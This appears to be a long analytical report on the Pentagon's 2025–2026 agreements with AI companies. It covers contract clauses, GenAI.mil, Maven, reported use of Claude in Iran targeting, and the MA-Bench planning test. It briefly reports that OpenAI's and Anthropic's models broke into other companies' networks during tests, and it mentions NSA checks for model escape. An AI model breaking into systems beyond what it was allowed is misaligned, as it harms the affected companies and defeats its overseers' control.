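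Others have made a similar case for closer contact. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, concluded that technical expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies" while the government tries to catch up. *When the world's at stake*, an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, collects several proposals for more structured exchanges of threat and risk information. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the government to name a central office for information on AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national security intelligence with AI developers. The July 2025 agreements already provide for some of this exchange, but with the Pentagon as a buyer and the companies as its suppliers.

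Khlaaf, who worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI before joining the AI Now Institute, considers the forecasting clause dangerous. She told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest. Its forecasts can affect whether the Pentagon buys a product and which safeguards it demands, so the company has a reason to play down some dangers. It may also have a reason to exaggerate others, since talk of an arms race, for example, can persuade a government to buy more AI. In Khlaaf's view, the AI companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and have focused on risks that serve their interests, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence.

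Khlaaf also doubts that the companies are competent to do this work. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during tests. She argues that if developers cannot contain a model during their own tests, the military should hesitate to rely on them for help with safeguards. She would prefer independent assessments. She called the present arrangement a "subversion of democratic processes" because companies would be taking over judgments that can lead to deaths.

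The companies have a real conflict of interest, and the contracts' reasoning doesn't resolve it, because having the best information about a product doesn't give a company a reason to share all of it. Khlaaf's other points are more open to dispute. The break-ins are evidence of poor control, but the public knows about them partly because the companies disclosed them, which counts against the idea that they report only what suits them. Many researchers with no stake in these companies also worry about threats to human existence, so a forecast that mentions such threats isn't necessarily self-serving.

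Her claim that the companies are becoming the judges of risk also goes further than the published clauses. These require the companies to make forecasts and take part in exercises, but do not let them decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The Pentagon could treat a forecast as one piece of evidence and check it against its own tests. The value of that check would depend on the quality of the tests, and the Pentagon has disclosed very little about them.

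When Khlaaf criticized the awards in 2025, she argued that the project needed a formal risk assessment because CDAO had said the models would address "critical national security challenges", DefenseScoop reported. She accepted that some research projects and experiments might not need one. She also argued that commercial models pose a much greater safety and security threat than models built specifically for the military.

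Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment to The Intercept on their agreements. OpenAI replied that its tools support "legitimate national security work", including cyber defense, and that its signed agreement contains the restrictions it has announced publicly. Its reply concerned how the military may use the models and did not address whether OpenAI should forecast the risks of its own products.

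### How amendments enlarged the work

Later versions of the 2025 agreements list more deliverables, the products and services a company must supply. The government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

OpenAI's agreement is the best documented. The company and the government accepted an expanded version, numbered P00003, on 6 February 2026. The disputed text on refusals has the same number. OpenAI says it rejected that wording before signing. If so, a different signed version exists, but neither the company nor the Pentagon gave it to The Intercept.

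The amendment of 27 February opened the military's classified networks to OpenAI's models. Google and xAI also agreed to let the Pentagon use on classified networks the tools they had been developing since 2025. Anthropic refused to sign an equivalent amendment without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which led to its break with the Pentagon. The War Department's official notice of May 2026, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies with classified-network agreements. Three of them had held 2025 prototype agreements: OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The others were Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

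In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified-network documents for companies other than OpenAI, so the public cannot yet tell whether OpenAI's amendment is typical.

### Company engineers inside military commands

Under the February amendment, OpenAI places its engineers within the military to help government employees install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components". A combatant command is a headquarters that directs American forces in one region, as Central Command does in the Middle East, or for one function, such as cyber operations. A service component is the part of the Army, Navy or another service that works under such a command, and a theater component supports operations in a region.

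OpenAI engineers could therefore work alongside the people who plan and run military operations. The clause permits these postings but does not require a particular number, and the published text does not describe the engineers' daily tasks. An engineer might connect a model to a command's document library, find out why it misreads a certain type of report, and ask colleagues at the company for a fix. Such work is hard to do remotely when the documents are classified.

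OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* presents the arrangement partly as a safeguard. It lists "AI expert involvement" after the contract's restrictions on surveillance, and promises that safety and alignment researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop". Alignment researchers try to make AI models behave as people intend. An engineer in a command might well notice misuse or a dangerous error that company staff in San Francisco would never hear about. But the engineer's job is also to make the product useful to the command, and to act as a safeguard the engineer would need the authority and willingness to object. The published clauses do not show whether an engineer can stop a particular use.

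Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of data and machine learning at the University of Cambridge, thinks the contracts show that the companies work much more closely with the Department than they had admitted. She told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Department on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". She also questioned the "firm red lines" that Anthropic and OpenAI announced against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because both had already signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. She therefore doubts the contractual limits that the companies say they want.

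The published clauses support her point about closeness. Under the agreements, company staff advise on strategy, train military personnel and take part in exercises, and OpenAI's engineers can now work inside commands. The evidence for her description of the systems is weaker. The clauses cover warfighting, intelligence and autonomous systems, but the passages that could confirm work on targeting or killing are redacted or too general. Agreeing to refine models for autonomous systems is also not the same as agreeing to build autonomous weapons. A company could sign such an agreement and still oppose those weapons, but it would need another clause to make its opposition binding.

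### Who owns the results

The clauses The Intercept published do not settle who owns the refined models, the software built around them or the data the two sides exchange. Each company could negotiate its own terms on these points.

The Pentagon issued general guidance on intellectual property in AI programs in August 2025, which Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* discusses. The guidance is meant to secure the rights the Pentagon needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system for as long as it is in service. It was issued a month after the last of the four awards, so it was probably too late to shape the original terms, but it could have influenced the 2026 amendments.

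Standard defense contracts give some idea of where negotiations might begin. The developer normally keeps ownership, and the government receives a license whose breadth depends largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it can use the result almost without restriction. If both sides paid, the government can generally use the result for its own purposes and share it with its other contractors. For commercial software, the government usually accepts the license the company offers other customers.

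Under these rules, the companies would keep their general models because they built them with their own money, and the Pentagon would keep control of its test data. The rules are harder to apply to a version of a model that a company has trained further on military data with Pentagon funding, because both sides have contributed to it.

Even a generous license might not help the Department much here, because further training changes the weights of an existing model, and a record of those changes is useless without the original weights. Anthropic, for one, does not share its weights. The contract records also suggest that the Pentagon is buying access more than ownership. HigherGov lists Google's agreement under product code DA10, which federal agencies use for business software provided as a service, and the other three agreements carry the same code. Customers normally pay to use such software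 and do not receive a copy to keep. The code only labels the purchase, however, and the signed terms could be different.

If the Pentagon changes suppliers, it can probably reuse its test datasets, its own documents and what its staff have learned about prompting models. It probably cannot move the refined model, so the new supplier would have to repeat the refinement. The published clauses also do not settle whether a company may use what it learns from military data to improve the products it sells to other customers.

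## How the models reach military users

Before a soldier can use a commercial AI model at work, someone has to install a copy in an approved cloud, get security officials to authorize it, connect it to military data and give the soldier a way to log in. The July 2025 agreements covered only part of this work, the development of prototypes. Models also reached military users through several routes that were older than the agreements or separate from them.

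### From the company to the screen

In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official gave the example of a logistics officer who wants a model to reconcile supply and maintenance records. Such records are often controlled unclassified information, which isn't secret but must be protected by agencies under a law or government policy. The officer therefore can't paste them into the public version of ChatGPT.

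Getting a model to military users begins with preparing a separate copy of it, which a former defense official who took part in tests for GenAI.mil described to Nextgov/FCW as "arduous". Staff have to find computing capacity, track users and their security permissions, compile the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds the environment for the model while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape.

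OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the military version of ChatGPT would run in an authorized government cloud, and that data from GenAI.mil would stay there and would not be used to train its "public or commercial models". That wording would still allow OpenAI to use the data for a model it built only for the government.

Formal approval takes two steps, according to DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). In the first, an accredited outside firm tests the security of the cloud service, DISA's staff review the results, and a DISA official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization. For anything more sensitive than basic unclassified data, part of the Department must also sponsor the application. In the second, the organization that wants to use the service decides whether to accept the risk to its own data. If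 it does, its authorizing official signs an authority to operate. If the Department designates a product as a service for everyone, one authority to operate can cover all the armed services and defense agencies.

A provisional authorization covers one product, not everything its maker sells. Software that runs on another company's cloud inherits that cloud's security record, good or bad, but still needs its own assessment. An AI company can therefore reach military users without building a secure data center, by putting its model in a cloud that is already approved.

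These checks concern whether someone could steal data, alter it or block access to it. They do not measure whether a model's answers are correct, so a fully authorized model could still misread the logistics officer's records.

The model also needs the records. The officer could upload a file, or the system could use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. A model built into a military data platform can work with records already stored there. The officer would see a chat page in a web browser or an AI feature inside a program already in use.

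### What each Impact Level admits

The Pentagon assigns cloud systems an Impact Level based on how sensitive their data is and how much harm a breach could do. The levels in use are 2, 4, 5 and 6. An earlier version of the scale had six levels, but DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into the others, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

| Impact Level | Data it admits | Usual connection for Pentagon staff |
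|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public data and some unclassified data of low sensitivity | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network |
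| "7" | Information above Secret | Outside DISA's cloud guide |

DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* describes a public website as a typical Level 2 system. Levels 4 and 5 both admit controlled unclassified information, and the official responsible for the data decides which level it needs. But data from a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or to command forces, must go in Level 5 or higher even when it is unclassified.

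Level 6 requires much more complete separation. The provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government customers, and its facilities and staff need security clearances. DISA expects the result to closely copy the provider's commercial service, but the public can't buy it.

Officials use "Level 7" for the most highly classified systems, but DISA's guide does not define it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls the term "semi-official". Systems above Secret follow other Pentagon policies, and the intelligence agencies have their own approved clouds for them. A claim that a model has cleared Level 7 is harder for outsiders to interpret than a claim about Level 5, because the Level 7 requirements are not in DISA's public guide.

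### Ask Sage and the Army's workspace

In May 2025, a month before OpenAI's award, the Army opened its Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace. The software company Ask Sage supplies the platform, which offers several companies' models through one interface. Soldiers and civilian staff register with their common access cards, the standard military ID.

The U.S. Army's launch article, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), lists Google's Gemini and a government version of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud among the available technologies. Army users could therefore use models from two of the four companies before CDAO made any of its awards. The Army used the workspace to write the article as a demonstration, and the list includes "LLM3A.3.3", probably a garbled reference to Meta's Llama 3.3.

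The workspace runs at Level 5 in the Army's own cloud, and in May the Army planned to extend it to SIPRNet and higher networks by the end of the month. Users had free access for 30 days, after which their organization had to supply a token. The Army's contract with Ask Sage has a ceiling of $49 million and allows orders for five years.

In June 2025, with CDAO's backing, Ask Sage received another $10 million for one year to open the workspace to the 11 combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion*, 2025). CDAO mentioned this Army service a month later when it announced the frontier AI awards.

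Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, had been the Air Force's chief software officer. He argued that nobody should depend on a single model, and said his product used several to check each other's answers, along with checks by conventional software. This can catch an error that only one model makes, but it is less useful when the models share a mistake, which can happen because companies train them on much of the same material.

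Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, thought commercial products were the right choice for office work and that the Army should stop trying to build its own equivalents. He considered targeting and battle planning, by contrast, specifically military. The Army had also blocked some uses, or in his words "denied people access to stuff that could get us in trouble".

### Advana and Maven Smart System

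The Pentagon can also put a model inside software that already holds its data. In July 2025 CDAO named the Advana data analytics platform, Maven Smart System and Edge Data Mesh nodes as places to do this. "Edge" usually means computing equipment close to where people work, which for the military can be far from a large data center.

In a press release carried by the National Law Review, CDAO said users could bring AI into tasks "that occur within the data environments themselves". For example, an analyst might ask a model about equipment repair figures in Advana without exporting them to a separate chatbot. That would save time and avoid creating another copy of sensitive data. CDAO did not say which companies' models Advana used, so it is unclear what part, if any, the four firms played.

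Palantir's Maven Smart System, software for military intelligence and targeting, brought Claude into classified military work. In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that government customers could use Claude in Palantir's AI platform. Palantir hosted Claude on AWS infrastructure in an environment with Level 6 accreditation, and said access had begun earlier that month. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) also reported the Level 6 rating. The announcement concerned Palantir's general AI platform, but by May 2026 Claude was in use on classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense.

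Claude entered Palantir's classified system eight months before Anthropic's July 2025 agreement and independently of it. The Pentagon was Palantir's customer for this work, and Claude was a component of what Palantir supplied. The July 2025 agreement created a direct relationship between Anthropic and CDAO, with its own terms and deliverables. Ending that agreement would not by itself have removed Claude from Maven, because the model there also had to be replaced.

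Other models replaced Anthropic's in 2026, after the Pentagon broke with the company. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told reporters in September that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved to other models "months ago". He said Maven's users were working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok, Vincent reported. Those users still work in Palantir's software, so the interface they see may not have changed.

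### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the widest of these channels, is a website the Department built for its whole workforce of more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would be added soon.

| Model | Expected date | Available on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | At launch | 9 December 2025 |
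| Grok | "Early 2026" | 31 August 2026 |
| ChatGPT | "Early July" 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Claude | Soon after the launch | Never added |

The Department signed its agreement to add Grok in December 2025 and announced the early 2026 target in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. It announced ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June, an OpenAI official gave the July estimate for ChatGPT's debut, which the trade site Nextgov/FCW published in Kelley and Konkel (2026), *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. Claude dropped out because of the dispute over limits on military use.

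All three models on GenAI.mil have Level 5 approval, so staff can use them with sensitive unclassified documents but not with anything marked Secret. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov/FCW that they did not want to use the site's models for combat. The Department of War (2026) AI strategy, a memo Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, describes GenAI.mil as a way to give staff the leading models "at all classification levels". The launches announced through August 2026 did not go beyond Level 5.

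Gemini came with document retrieval and a connection to Google Search. The Department of War claimed in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that the search connection would ensure reliable answers and "dramatically" reduce the risk of invented ones. Searching helps a model with recent facts, but the page it finds may be wrong, or the model may misread a correct one. The Department published no measurements with this claim and did not explain how much of a user's question leaves the secure environment when the model searches the web.

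ChatGPT Mil, the military version of ChatGPT, launched with chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, with more features to follow. A project keeps related files and conversations together, and a custom GPT is a version of the chatbot with saved instructions for a recurring task. The Department of War called the launch the "adoption phase" of a partnership it had formed with OpenAI in 2025. That description links ChatGPT Mil to OpenAI's original agreement more explicitly than the Grok announcement links Grok to xAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that user data stays inside the military's environment, as it does with other tools on the site.

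The military's Grok comes from Starshield AI, which uses SpaceX's brand name for its government business. Users can choose between a fast mode, an expert mode and an automatic setting. The Department of War says they can also keep projects and write reusable "playbooks" that record how to do a task. In December 2025 the Department had promised that Grok would provide "real‑time global insights" from X, but it did not mention this feature in its August description of the product.

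With three models on one site, users can compare answers. The Air Force's Personnel Center suggested in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that staff could now get "a first, second and third opinion".

GenAI.mil still lacked several functions in September 2026. A U.S. official who used the site told Vincent that it had no API, which would let other programs send it requests. The official also couldn't build agents or use the site inside an email inbox. The complaint about agents is puzzling, because the Department had offered its agent-building tool since March, and CDAO staff had taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to use it in July. Perhaps the official's account lacked the tool, or the official meant agents that can act in other programs, such as by sorting and answering email. Such agents would have little to act on without an API or a link to the inbox.

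### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI directly on its classified networks. The announcement first named seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS. The Pentagon added Oracle within hours, and the War Department's release now lists all eight. The Washington Examiner's early report, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, apparently left Google out of its headline count because news of Google's deal had come out earlier that week.

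OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, through xAI, make their own frontier models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle run large clouds that can host other companies' models. Nvidia is best known for the chips that run AI, and Reflection is a young company that Nvidia backs. Michael said the Department had deliberately combined infrastructure companies with makers of both proprietary and open source models. Customers can run an open model on their own computers, so they depend less on the developer for continued access.

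The agreements cover Levels 6 and 7. According to the Department, the companies' products will help staff combine data, understand a situation and make decisions in "complex operational environments". The Department did not announce when each product would be available or how much, if anything, it would pay. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details, so the eight new products may not all have been ready to use on the day of the announcement.

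The May agreements are for deploying products in "lawful operational use", whereas CDAO made the July 2025 awards to develop prototypes. Five of the eight companies in the May agreements received no 2025 award, so their agreements cannot be extensions of those awards. OpenAI, Google and xAI, however, had already agreed to extend their 2025 work to classified networks. The Department did not explain whether its May announcement referred to those earlier changes, to new contracts or to both. The Washington Examiner reported that OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools were already deployed for military scenarios and that the new agreements extended them to everyday operations.

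Anthropic was the only one of the four 2025 companies missing from the list. Michael defended the larger group, arguing it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". By September he estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

Direct deployment could give the Department more control than it has when a model comes as part of Palantir's software. The Department can negotiate with the developer and use the same model in several programs. It also has to arrange more itself, including secure computing capacity, access to the right data and a usable interface, much of which Palantir supplied in Maven. Vincent notes that suppliers, security levels and deployment methods vary between the Pentagon's systems, so a model that works in one won't automatically be available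 in another.

### What can go wrong along the way

The most visible problem has been delay. ChatGPT appeared on GenAI.mil 203 days after the Department announced it, and Nextgov/FCW attributed at least part of the wait to security testing. Grok arrived months after its target of early 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use* (2026) reported that it launched more than a year after the contract.

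A change of ownership may have contributed to the delay in launching Grok. DISA expects six months' notice before a cloud provider changes owners so that it can review the risks, and July 2026 correspondence from Senator Warren's office describes xAI as part of SpaceX. But the Department gave no reason for the delay when it launched Grok, and it isn't clear that DISA's rule applied.

Hegseth wants much faster approvals. In his January memo he ordered CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He also called for organizations to accept each other's authorizations more quickly. A new board can waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech reported by Air University, the Air Force's center for professional military education, he said the Department now treats barriers such as slow authorization and testing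 as "operational risks".

A good argument for the 30-day target is that AI companies release new models every few months, so a seven-month approval process may give users a model that its maker has already replaced. A first installation takes longer than an update because engineers have to build the environment first. Later versions of ChatGPT may therefore still be able to meet the target, even though the first took 203 days.

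A deadline may leave too little time to find problems. A new model can behave differently from the old one even in the same cloud, and in July 2025 an update to the software around Grok was enough to produce its antisemitic posts. DISA has a process for controlling changes to services it has already authorized, but an update can alter more than a service's security. Hegseth openly accepted this trade-off, writing that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

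Outsiders cannot easily check whether the Department is meeting its target, because the launch notices for ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government give the product names but not the model versions. A product can keep the same name for years whether or not its underlying model changes.

DISA can revoke a provisional authorization if a provider stops meeting its security duties, and a product built on another company's cloud may lose its authorization if that cloud loses its own. DISA regards revocation as an extreme measure and tries to resolve problems with the provider first. A model that passes every test can still become unavailable because of a fault in a service it depends on or a dispute with its supplier, as Maven's users found with Claude.

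Some units may be unable to reach the model. OpenAI told Nextgov/FCW that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat partly because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. Headquarters staff will usually have both, but a unit in the field may not if an enemy is jamming its communications.

The last gap is between the model and the software people use for their jobs. Hegseth told program managers to build systems with documented interfaces so other companies could connect to them, but GenAI.mil had no API in September 2026, according to the official who spoke to Vincent. If that account is right, the logistics officer would still have to export the supply and maintenance records, upload them to the site, and copy the corrections back by hand. The officer would have to repeat this whenever the records changed.

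## What the models have been used for, and how well they work

The Pentagon's most widespread known use of the four companies' models is office work, which officials have described openly. Much less is public about uses closer to combat. The main reports on those, from The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, concern Anthropic's Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. The table begins with the use furthest from combat.

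| Use | Who described it | Model | What the Pentagon has confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Pentagon officials | Gemini; ChatGPT and Grok from 31 August 2026 | The use and the models |
| Planning and logistics | Pentagon officials, The Washington Post | Claude in Maven, later ChatGPT and Grok | What Maven does, but not each model's part |
| Intelligence analysis | The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post | Claude | That AI tools sift data, but not which tools |
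| Target identification | Pentagon officials, both newspapers | Claude in Maven | Maven's role, but not Claude's |

### Office work

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said AI could draft one of his annual reports to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Jacob Glassman, one of his deputies, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for another report to Congress. About a week later, the team told him the result was "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones. If the team used a model from one of the four companies, it must have been Gemini, the only one of their models on the site at the time.

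The Department of War claims that GenAI.mil has cut many tasks "from months to days", but gave no measurements with the claim. Accuracy matters too, since someone has to check a quickly produced draft for errors before Congress relies on it.

On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force AI system that helps decide how secret a piece of information is. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the Department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials now make. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported that the Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use, so the four companies may not be involved. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security thought automation could reduce errors and overclassification.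 He also warned that the system could make its own mistakes faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from several harmless-looking releases.

### GenAI.mil's users

The latest usage figures conflict. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). About half a million of them seemed to use generative AI almost every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that weekly figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. A site can't have more users in one week than it has had in total. Mazol's total may have been out of date, or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people.

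A claim Michael made in June has a similar problem. He said 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026), three times Mazol's later estimate of near-daily users. In May the Department's research office reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, figures repeated in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per person since the site opened in December. Some users had joined only recently, but the average is still hard to reconcile with daily use by everyone. Michael's figure was more likely the number of people who had tried the site at least once. That would fit the trend from April, when Glassman counted 1.2 million "discrete users", as DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

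Officials compare these totals with a starting point of 80,000 users. Michael dated that number to December 2025, while Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, the Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, had attracted 700,000 users by the time it closed in December 2025. Unless the 80,000 were only the regular users, the Pentagon has overstated the growth. The totals through August cover only the use of Gemini.

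Some staff distrusted GenAI.mil when it launched. A message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their screens, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers.

By September 2026 two officials with access to the site had given Vincent very different accounts of it. One used AI for "anything I can" and had ordered that nobody bring in a product without running it through AI at least once. The official called the tool imperfect and had issued the order partly to force staff to learn a new skill. The other, who pays for Claude at home, said they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems, and warned the Department not to "oversell where we are in the AI journey".

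The accounts are compatible, since a tool can be useful and still be much worse than the commercial version. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and it reflects the whole setup as well as the model. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections to email and other software, and a better model would not fix that. The number of users is a poor measure of usefulness, because staff under the edict may use AI only to satisfy a supervisor.

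Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said at the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants the Department to match the size of the model to the task, which would reduce running costs.

### Planning, logistics and intelligence

CDAO's GenAI.mil Task Force is streamlining workflows for two combat units, the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). These workflows could be anything from leave requests to plans for moving troops.

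Maven is closer to operations, and more than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official whom Harper cited. It shows commanders information that they previously had to gather from "eight or nine systems", in Stanley's words. It also proposes courses of action, including which unit should carry out a strike, how it should approach and what weapons it should use. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* cites a Washington Post report that the military uses the system containing Claude to track logistics, summarize intelligence from the field and suggest targets. Planners, analysts and the officers who choose targets therefore use the same software, so a model's error in an intelligence summary, for example, could end up in a strike plan.

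### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an Arms Control Association article, reports that senior officials said they had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

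Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Klare writes that since Claude's addition, commanders have been able to request lists of a particular kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. He does not separate Claude's contribution from that of the rest of the system. Project Maven was using computer vision to search drone footage years before Palantir added Claude, so the "AI" that found a target was not necessarily a language model.

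The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Central Command and other headquarters used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification, and battle scenario simulations", according to The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic’s Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the military used Maven to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Claude had reportedly also helped in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), but its task there is not public.

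Central Command confirmed to Bloomberg that it was using a range of AI tools to manage large amounts of data, but declined to discuss specific systems (*US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the tools sifted data in seconds so leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. In September Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. His remark confirms that they had used Anthropic's model, but it is weak evidence of the models' quality because he was defending his own decision to change suppliers.

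It is well established that the military used Maven to choose targets in Iran and that Claude was part of Maven. The evidence that Claude itself helped identify targets comes mainly from unnamed sources. The public does not know how many targets Claude suggested, how often officers rejected them, or how many were wrong. Claude reached Maven through Palantir, so its use in Iran is not evidence that a prototype from the July 2025 agreements worked.

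Speed is both the main advantage officials cite and the critics' main worry. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI had greatly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many officers can review targets at once and planners may have approved some before the war. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine recommends.

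### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. U.S. officials told The New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. It is unknown whether any AI model played a part.

The most specific evidence is a preliminary assessment by Central Command. According to Klare, it found that U.S. intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. He adds, apparently still describing the assessment, that the site was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also calls AI's role unclear, and officials, who blamed "human error in wartime", told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused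 the mistake.

These statements do not necessarily contradict each other. An outdated map is a human failure, and software that relied on it could have put the school on a list. In that case, AI would have passed on a human mistake that the reviewers then failed to catch. Even so, the list could have come from a part of Maven other than Claude. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the strike had involved his company's tools, he said he did not know.

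Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, asked about a death in the American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A military spokesperson replied that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If its records for Iran are no better, even a thorough investigation could fail to establish whether a particular strike there relied on it.

### Tests of military planning and judgment

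As of early December 2026, no official evaluation of the prototypes built under the July 2025 agreements is public. The Pentagon may have carried out its promised assessment in secret. The best public evidence of how well the models work therefore comes from outside experiments on commercial models, which may behave differently from the military versions.

The test closest to real staff work is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which covers mission analysis, the planning step in which a military staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. It tested 20 models on ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. Another AI model graded the resulting briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that experts had written. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning tools to the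 Pentagon.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came next on a score that gives more weight to important items, though the margins were too small to separate neighboring models. Briefs from the 16 models in the main comparison included 58 percent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those that a planner had to infer. Models did especially badly at identifying what information a commander would still need before deciding.

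At least 60 percent of the missed points were simple omissions. In a scenario about an intervention in Cuba, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only of "willing regional partners". That phrase might seem fine to a reader, but a staff could not plan from it. The average brief also contained three to five mistakes that the experts had specifically warned against, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 per brief. The content filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief in one scenario and four of five in another.

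No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so it is unclear whether a military staff would score above or below 62 percent. Four planners graded a sample of the answers and agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences in score are less meaningful.

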